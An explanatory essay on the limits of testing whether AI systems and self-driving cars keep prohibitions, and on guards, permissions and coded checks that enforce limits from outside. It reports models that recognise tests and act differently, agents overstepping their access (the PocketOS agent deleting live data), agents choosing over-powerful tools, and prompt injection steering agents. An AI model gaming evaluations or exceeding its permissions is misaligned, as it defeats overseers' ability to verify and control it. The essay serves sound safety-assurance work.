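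All of this depends on the developer wanting to keep the prohibition. A refusal in a well-defended commercial model will probably also withstand a casual attacker, at least on biology, but experts with a day to work on it have got past it. In open models, anyone able to fine-tune the model has been able to remove the refusal.

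## How much testing would show that a prohibition holds?

Testing a prohibition 1,000 times without a violation does not show that the violation rate is zero, because a system that breaks the rule once in 2,000 occasions would still pass such a test about 61 percent of the time. In the 1990s, as endoscopic surgery was spreading, some surgeons similarly claimed to have had no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication they had not yet seen could still happen, and gave a simple formula for how common it could be, which works equally well for violations of a prohibition.

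### The rule of three

Let p be the true violation rate and n the number of trials, where a trial is one occasion on which the prohibition applies. If the trials are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the one where

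(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If people use the system 100,000 times a day in situations where the prohibition applies, a clean test leaves these possibilities open:

| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
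| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 3 million | One in a million | One every ten days |

The limit is the highest rate consistent with the test result, and the true rate may be much lower. The 5 percent means that a system with a rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time, not that there is a 5 percent chance that the rate is above the limit. For 99 percent confidence instead of 95, the limit is 4.6/n.

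One violation in n trials raises the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A company that sees one violation in 1,000 trials can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 0.47 percent. If it fixes the fault and wants to report a test with no violations, it has to run the 1,000 trials again, because the old ones tested a different system.

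### Small rates over many tasks

A violation rate that sounds low can make a violation almost certain over a few weeks. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.1 percent of tasks, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 percent over 1,000 tasks (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 99.3 percent over 5,000. An office where 50 people each give an agent five tasks a day would reach 5,000 tasks in 20 working days.

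For a 95 percent chance of getting through those 5,000 tasks without a violation, the office needs an agent that violates the prohibition about once in 100,000 tasks. Showing that an agent is this reliable would take about 300,000 clean trials, or 60 for each planned task. The ratio is about the same for any number of tasks, so a test with no more trials than there are planned tasks can't give much assurance that the agent will complete them all without a violation.

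### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

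Waymo's fleet is much larger than that. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 138 weeks. If someone died in a crash during that time, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Even this would show only that the death rate is below the human one. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 85 years at Waymo's 2025 pace, before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20 percent. Safer cars would need even longer, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

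Claims about injuries can be tested with far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need about four million injury-free miles to show that it does no worse. Waymo drove that far in two weeks. No real fleet will go long without an injury, but injuries happen often enough to count.

A single prohibition can also be easier to test than overall safety, because the time needed depends on how often the rule applies. Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000 stopped buses with their stop arms out, ten weeks without a violation would show that the cars break the rule less than once in 10,000 encounters. Someone would have to record every encounter, though, and fatality-free miles on an empty freeway wouldn't count.

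### What an update does to earlier evidence

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same system, but Waymo would probably change its software several times in 138 weeks. If it released new software every ten weeks (an invented figure), each version would drive about 20 million miles. Driving that far without a death would rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

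Most updates leave most of the software alone, so discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict. But someone has to show, with evidence other than the mileage, that an update could not have affected the behaviour in question. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, undermined the school-bus rule by changing a different part of the software.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Testers have to run the repaired program for a long time to be confident that the repair has not introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault barely improves reliability, and the repair may introduce a new fault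 that causes an error every week.

### The case against relying on tests

Engineers made a more general version of this argument about aircraft software long before robotaxis. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

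They also considered whether testers could demonstrate the required reliability sooner by repairing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. One program in an earlier experiment failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for the flight computer, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

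Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Nearly twelve times as much testing and repair lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

They also give a striking result for someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For that person, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

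t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a typical program of this kind to run for a billion hours without failing, someone would need to have already watched it do so for a billion hours.

A requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft carrying it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

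Such testing is more feasible for language models, because developers can run tests quickly and in parallel. Three million agent runs of five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, which 1,000 copies could finish in ten or eleven days. A large developer could therefore show a rate below one in a million for a particular prohibition, at least under the conditions of its test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their argument and agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But they say this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the software that runs the test and judges the results is trustworthy.

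### Evidence other than testing

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so test driving adds to existing confidence. The criticism is fair, but the contributor also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

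A good track record justifies only moderate confidence. Suppose a company's last ten products all met their safety requirement. For someone with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it too. This assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing measure of similarity between software products. The assumption may be especially doubtful for a new language model, because further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

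Analyzing the design can sometimes give stronger assurance than testing. An engineer can prove that a coded rule will keep a car stopped whenever a stopped school bus is on its list of objects. But the proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, so it doesn't help if the perception system fails to list the bus. A trained constraint isn't written as a line of code, so it can't be proved to hold in this way.

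Design analysis can also support the use of several safeguards. If a model and a separate filter each miss one forbidden request in 1,000, and their failures are independent, together they should miss one in a million. But failures are usually not independent, and if the filter missed half the requests that the model missed, the combined rate would be one in 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote separate versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version.

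Analyses of this kind also have a poor record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". Even an honest analyst can leave something out, and Strigini says the problem is not about human wickedness.

The remaining option is to release a system in stages and accept less certainty at the start. Littlewood and Strigini suggest in their 2011 article that some systems could have less strict requirements early in their working life. They think society should then treat the release as a decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports. If an agent has handled 10,000 tasks without a violation and nothing else is known about it, the formula above gives a 50% chance of at least one violation in the next 10,000. It therefore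 makes sense to increase use gradually, for example by doubling it, and to stop when something goes wrong. This works for harms that people can repair, such as the deletion of a file that has a backup, but it is unsuitable for harms as serious as helping someone build a biological weapon.

### How a clean test can mislead

The 3/n rule depends on assumptions that tests of AI systems often violate. One is that the trials are independent. Suppose a company runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and sees no violation. If each scenario either always or never provokes one, the company has effectively run 50 trials, not 1,000, and can rule out only violation rates above about 6 percent. Repeats are still useful when a model breaks a rule only some of the time in the same scenario. But GPT-5's failures on reworded requests seemed to cluster in particular requests, so testers will usually learn more from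 new scenarios than from repeats. Robotaxis have a similar problem, since thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same snowstorm.

Butler and Finelli also assumed that the chance of failure stays constant while a system runs. They note that if it changes, testers have to measure it separately at each stage of the run. Agents can lose a rule when their context window fills up, so even a million five-minute sessions without a violation are weak evidence of what an agent will do in its third hour.

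A related assumption is that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert its reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. A small mismatch can matter more than the size of the test. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's sessions are long enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent breaks a rule in 30 percent of those, the rate in the inbox experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. At 100,000 sessions a day, it would commit 300 violations a day. A test of only short sessions would reveal none of them, however many sessions it included.

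The upper limit on the violation rate also depends on how many violations testers notice. If they notice only a fraction d, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). A thousand trials with no noticed violations then rule out rates above 0.6 percent if testers catch half of all violations, and above 3 percent if they catch a tenth. Automatic checks like the one in RULES and models that grade other models' replies can both miss violations.

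### Models that recognise tests

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which it can often do from clues such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password. Aircraft software, by contrast, responds to a given input in the same way whether or not it is being tested.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Figures like these may be too low, because a model can be influenced by clues that it is being tested without mentioning them.

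How much recognition weakens testing depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises 20.6 percent of its tests at random and always follows the rules in those. Of 1,000 clean runs, 794 would still be informative, and the limit would rise only from 0.3 to about 0.38 percent. But if the model recognised every test that involved a dangerous request, its clean record on those tests would be no evidence of how it handles real dangerous requests. The overall recognition rate isn't enough to tell which case applies.

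Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use and found that tests do not always make a model look safer than it is. A developer therefore cannot correct for a model's recognition of tests by assuming that the true violation rate is higher than the measured one. More realistic tests would help, especially ones built from records of real use.

### Forecasting rare violations

Ordinary tests record only whether each reply broke the rule, but a model that refuses a request may have been very close to answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured this closeness and used it to predict violations too rare to appear in a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

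One method measures the probability that a given request will produce a forbidden reply, which can be far below 1 percent and still not zero. A developer can often read the probability of a specific reply directly from the model. Otherwise, the developer can send the same request many times and count the forbidden replies. The method then extrapolates from the ten requests with the highest probabilities to a much larger number of requests.

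Each request has some probability p of producing the forbidden reply. The extrapolation relies on the tendency of −log p for the worst request to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst of 100 requests produces the forbidden reply once in 22,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 1,100. Using natural logarithms, −log p has fallen from 10 to 7, a factor of 0.7. If it falls by the same factor twice more, the worst of 100,000 requests will produce the reply about once in 31 attempts. A developer that saw no violations in its test would then have good reason to expect some after release.

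To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes and models, this figure was 72 percent. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

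A factor of ten is a wide margin, since it could mean 30 violations a day or 300. But a forecast with that margin is still far more informative than a test of 900 requests with no violations, which can only give an upper limit on the violation rate. The forecasts also showed that violations can become likely even when no single request is very likely to cause one, because many tiny probabilities add up.

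Researchers have tested the method less thoroughly on the kind of rule a company might put in a system prompt. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But as the researchers acknowledge, a model's answer to such a question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

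They also never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many requests as they tested, whereas a popular model handles billions of requests a day. They drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so their forecasts may not hold if an attacker changes tactics after each refusal or customers start using a model for a new kind of work.

Developers also want examples of rare violations so they can find out what triggers them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a chosen behaviour, such as profanity or suddenly switching languages. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies, the baseline must sample about a million replies to find each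 example.

### Monitoring after release

Real use quickly provides enough trials of a prohibition that applies often. One that applies 100,000 times a day gets three million trials in a month, under the conditions in which it has to hold. But many prohibitions apply rarely. If a system is used 100,000 times a day and only one use in 1,000 involves the forbidden act, the prohibition gets 100 trials a day, and three million trials would take about 82 years.

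Monitoring also depends on noticing violations, which is harder than in a test because nobody knows in advance where to look. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a single media report. It reasoned that Waymo's cars drove so many miles that similar incidents had very likely happened before. The later counts from Austin and Atlanta confirmed this. A violation found by chance suggests that others went unnoticed, so it should prompt a search of the logs.

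A long clean record can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The record was good evidence about the years it covered, but it did not rule out a rare fault with large consequences.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor near misses as well as violations. A developer would keep measuring how likely real requests were to produce a forbidden reply, and update its forecast of how long the model could stay in use at low risk. Unlike a test before release, the forecast would reflect new kinds of requests as users sent them. This would be most valuable where even one violation is too many, because the developer could withdraw or repair the model before the first one happened.

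## Do limits enforced outside the model hold better?

A limit enforced outside the model can hold no matter how the model behaves, so it needs far less testing than a rule the model has to follow. How well it holds depends largely on what it has to detect. Three prohibitions on Uber's test car in Tempe show this. The car was not supposed to drive itself outside the routes Uber had mapped, drive itself in heavy rain or snow, or hit people.

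Software enforced the route limit. According to the NTSB, an operator could switch on the driving system only when the car was on a mapped route. The system continually compared kerbs, buildings and road markings with the stored map to confirm the car's position. It sounded an alert before the car left the mapped area and gradually slowed the car if the operator did not take over. Uber relied on the operator to enforce the weather limit. The system depended on perception to avoid people, and its perception failed in Tempe.

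A position on a map is fairly easy to check, because buildings stay where they are and Uber could record them in advance. If there is doubt, not starting is a safe response. Someone has to judge whether rain is "heavy", because the word has no sharp boundary. A pedestrian can appear anywhere, perhaps pushing a bicycle, and the car may have only a few seconds to recognise her. If it braked hard whenever it was in doubt, other cars would often hit it from behind.

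The easiest limit to enforce may not prevent the worst harm, though. The Tempe crash happened on a mapped route, so the route lock worked but did not prevent it.

### Guards

In engineering, a guard is a simple component that checks or blocks the actions of a more complex one. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that AI systems in dangerous jobs need guards. Strong confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of how it works. Nobody has this for a neural network with millions or billions of learned weights, and testing alone cannot make up for it. They therefore recommend that designers trust the network as little as possible and surround it with conventional software they understand.

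A guard has to detect an unacceptable action and have a safe alternative. It does not have to drive well or work out why the network chose the action. For example, a drone can be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, so an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it strays. Designers can sometimes make a guard easier to build by changing the job, such as by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track so that it does not need to recognise cyclists.

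Cars on public roads are much harder to guard. If a car's learned perception system misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on that system protects the pedestrian no better than the planner's own coded rules do. Bloomfield and Rushby call such guards "unassured" because they depend on the kind of component they are supposed to check.

The guard could have its own simple sensor, such as a radar connected to the brakes. Such a guard is much easier to verify, but it reacts late and abruptly and covers few hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic braking in ordinary cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Emergency braking also would not stop a robotaxi from blocking a fire engine.

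They therefore suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits and a third can shut it down. In a car, the main system might mistake an obstacle for a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The third layer, a simple backup, would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own learned perception might avoid the emergency stop by changing lanes earlier. Nobody could prove that the middle layer works, but it would make emergency stops rarer, and people are more likely to accept a crude backup that seldom acts.

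### A distance rule with a proof

A set of formal rules for self-driving cars shows what a guard can guarantee when its information is right. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that others will never hit it, so RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash. It puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind.

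The minimum gap to the car ahead is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The car behind is moving at speed v and the car ahead at speed u. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the car ahead brakes at B or less. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes. The third term is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

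Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The gap is then

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

The proof assumes that the cars start with a safe gap, which must become unsafe before they can collide. When it does, the rear car begins its response and then brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes the safe gap just large enough for this in the worst case, so the cars cannot collide in the meantime. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the distance rule for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

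All of this depends on the numbers in the formula. If one of them is wrong, a car that keeps 40 metres away may be too close:

| What is actually true | Gap the car needs |
|---|---|
| All the numbers are right | 40 m |
| The car ahead is doing 15 m/s, not 20 | 51 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 45 m |
| The car behind can brake at only 3 m/s², not 4 | 59 m |

In the second case, the car behind could obey the rule as its software calculates it and still hit the car ahead at about 9 m/s (21 mph) if that car brakes as hard as it can. If the error is instead in position, and the car ahead is five metres closer than the software calculates, the real gap is five metres too short.

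A monitor that looks for implausible sensor readings may miss such errors. The monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) reliably detected a constant error in another vehicle's speed only when the error exceeded about 6 m/s, so it could miss the 5 m/s error in this example. It did better with brief errors, which make a vehicle seem to accelerate impossibly fast.

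More cautious assumptions make the rule safer but less practical. If the software assumes that the car ahead can stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which would make the level of permitted risk a public decision.

### The dispute over provable safety

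Some people think that proofs of this kind could make whole AI systems safe in a much stronger sense than testing can. The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* makes a deliberately limited version of this case:

1. Engineers can already prove that the small core of an operating system is free of certain bugs, such as some memory errors.
2. They can measure how often sensors fail, and use error detection and spare sensors to make failures rare.
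3. Simple, verified code can block any manoeuvre that RSS forbids, whatever the neural network proposes.
4. The car will then cause a crash only if its sensors are wrong or one of the proof's assumptions is false, so engineers can put a limit on the risk.

The essay does not claim that this would make AI safe in general. It says the proof depends on a model of the physical world and does not cover everything other people do, such as jumping in front of the car where there is no crosswalk.

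The third step is the strongest, because such a guard would rule out a class of planning mistakes. But planning mistakes may be a small part of the problem, since they were the smallest category in Cummings's classification of California crashes.

The second step is much weaker because a perception system's failure rate depends on what is in front of it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that methods for guaranteeing that small changes to an image won't fool a network have not scaled to a car's object detector. Even if they did, the detector could still give the same wrong answer for an image and every slightly altered version of it.

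For redundancy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect every object. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the systems, compared with a billion hours for a direct test. In a simplified calculation, two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can show such independence. A scene like the Cruise crash might defeat every system, since training data would be unlikely to include a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels.

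One reply, from *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), is that only errors that keep the car from following the safety rule should count as sensing failures. Mistaking a bus for a lorry would not matter if the car measured the bus's position and speed correctly. This standard is easier to meet, but as the table shows, modest errors in those measurements are enough to break the guarantee.

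Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that worn brakes, ice, slopes and bends all change how fast a car can stop. They also found that the RSS formula can miss a collision when the rear car has the better brakes. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at 4, the formula gives a gap of zero because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car needs a gap of nearly two metres to avoid hitting the car ahead while both are still moving. The original proof is valid but does not cover this case, because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes.

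Koopman and colleagues still think proofs are worth having. They suggest dividing the world into narrow sets of conditions, such as a dry, flat road or an icy hill, and proving safety for each. The car could then follow the vehicle ahead more closely on a dry road, because it wouldn't have to allow for ice. The uncertainty would then be whether the car had correctly identified the conditions.

A proof also covers only the rules someone has written down. A car could pass a stopped school bus and still comply with the distance rule if it kept a safe distance from every other vehicle.

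### Limits on software agents

Software agents are easier to guard than cars in one important way. An agent usually acts by calling a tool, and the call specifies the exact action, such as "cancel reservation 4152", so a guard can read it without a camera.

The simplest limit is to give the agent few permissions. An agent that only suggests which emails to delete can be given permission to read them but not to delete them. It then cannot empty the inbox, even if its instructions have dropped out of the context window. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent sees, when it may use them, the recipient or amount in each call, the data each call returns, and the authority the agent can pass to another agent.

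*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says an agent can typically use all its tools, whether or not the task requires them. Agents don't reliably choose only the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases.

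Choosing the right permissions for every task takes work, so *Progent* (2025) lets a language model set them from the user's request and update them as the agent works. Ordinary software can then enforce the permissions exactly, but the model may have set them too broadly. A malicious instruction hidden in a document might cause it to do so.

Another limit is required confirmation. An instruction to ask before deleting anything works only if the agent follows it. If the deletion tool does not run until a person has approved that particular deletion, the limit holds even if the agent forgets the instruction.

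Reversible deletion makes mistaken deletions easy to undo rather than preventing them. The delete command moves files to a store that the agent's account cannot empty, where they are kept for 30 days, for example. This would not help with a leaked password, which nobody can take back. Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, which they were not at PocketOS.

### Checking each action with ordinary code

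Permissions are too coarse to enforce many company rules. An airline's AI agent, for example, needs to cancel some reservations but must not cancel others. A few lines of code can check the fare, the insurance and the time of booking before each cancellation, and block any cancellation the rules forbid.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four checks of this kind on a simulated airline. The airline's tools carried out any properly formed request, even one that its written policy prohibited. Without the checks, 78 percent of GPT-4o mini's failures left the wrong data in the system without producing an error message, so nobody watching would have noticed. When a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could try something else. The share of tasks completed correctly changed as follows:

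| Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat with 750 runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Safety measures often reduce the amount of useful work an agent does, but here the agent completed more tasks, because a forbidden change to the records would have made the task fail anyway. Even after a check blocked a bad action, the agent often didn't find the right one. On tasks where a check blocked an action, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, so it still failed about two-thirds of them.

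Of the four checks, the one on cancellations produced nearly all the benefit, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Only 5 percent of another check's blocks were correct, and the rest stopped permitted actions. The checks also blocked actions in 43 of the 250 runs with GPT-5.2. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the newer model still attempts forbidden changes, but some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

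In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules, extra checks added little. A company that controls its own tools can therefore enforce its rules in those tools, where they apply to every agent and employee.

*SOCpilot* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that plan responses to computer security incidents. In 800 runs, every violation involved a step that required approval. A coded check reduced the violation rate towards zero, and the plans still covered the necessary tasks. Other rules, such as those making a step mandatory, were never triggered, so the result is evidence only about approvals.

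Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Sending an email is usually harmless, but not if the agent is following instructions from a malicious document and the email contains private data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which documents and messages could have influenced each action. It blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data could have influenced it. FORGE does not have to detect the malicious instruction or determine why the agent is trying to send the email.

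Palumbo and colleagues say the guarantee holds only if the written policy matches what the user wants, every action passes through the check, and the recorded facts are true. FORGE treats any fact it cannot establish as false, so a rule against sending sensitive data will let a file through if nobody has labelled it sensitive. A rule that requires a recorded approval for payments, however, will block a payment if the record is missing. Uber's route lock likewise prevented the system from starting unless the car was on a mapped route. Rules that block an action until a required fact is established are usually safer where a wrong action would do serious harm, although they delay more legitimate work.

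### Acts and meanings

Outside checks work best when a prohibition names an act that software can observe. They become less reliable as the prohibition depends more on meaning or consequences:

| Prohibition | What an outside check has to determine |
|---|---|
| Do not write to this database | Whether the account has write permission |
| Pay no more than $500 without approval | The amount and whether an approval exists |
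| Do not share customer data with outsiders | What counts as customer data and who is an outsider |
| Deceive no one | What the reader will come to believe and whether it is true |

For the last rule, the guard has to interpret the conversation about as well as the model does. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which could come in the same words from a plagiarist or from a person writing in a second language. They conclude that guards built on general principles, such as ethics or the law, cannot give strong assurance. Classifiers that screen for requests about biological weapons face the same difficulty because they also have to interpret meaning.

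A company can replace a vague prohibition with one that software can check. To reduce the risk of deception, for instance, it could block an agent's messages to customers until an employee has read them. This rule may be worth having, but it does not prohibit deception itself. It would also delay honest messages, and the agent could still mislead the employee.

Even identifying an act can be hard when an agent uses a computer by clicking on a screen. A click in the same place might scroll the page on one website and submit a visa application on another. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that fine-grained access rules suit agents with clearly defined tools much better than agents that operate browsers and phones.

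### How external limits fail

External limits fail mostly because people set them up badly. An agent can act outside its assigned task wherever its credentials allow it. At PocketOS, an agent assigned to a practice system had credentials that let it delete live data. Such mistakes are easy to make because broad credentials avoid the repeated permission errors that someone would otherwise have to fix.

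Isolation can also be misconfigured, as in the 2026 security tests that developers thought were cut off from the internet. Such a mistake affects every run and may go unnoticed until an agent uses the opening. Before the agent starts, a developer can catch the simplest mistakes by having an ordinary program try to reach the internet from inside the test, but this won't reveal a subtle software flaw that a skilled agent might find.

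Coded rules can have gaps too. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If PocketOS had turned its rule against destructive git commands into a coded check, the check would have blocked those commands every time but still let the agent delete the database through its hosting provider. A check can also crash. Reddy and colleagues designed theirs to let the action through in that case, so that a crash wouldn't block legitimate work. This is reasonable for a simulated airline but would be a poor choice for protecting a company's only copy of its records.

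Human confirmation fails when people approve without looking. Bloomfield and Rushby describe automation bias, a well-known tendency for people who supervise a machine to come to trust it completely. Uber cut the number of operators in its test cars from two to one, which the NTSB says made the remaining operator's task harder and removed a safeguard. The company could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. A Waymo car also drove past a loading school bus because of a single wrong answer from a remote worker.

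A person who had to review many requests, almost all of them harmless, would find it hard to stay alert. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The person would see a harmful request about once every five working days. Narrow permissions and coded checks can handle most actions automatically, so that a person decides only on the few that are serious and hard to undo.
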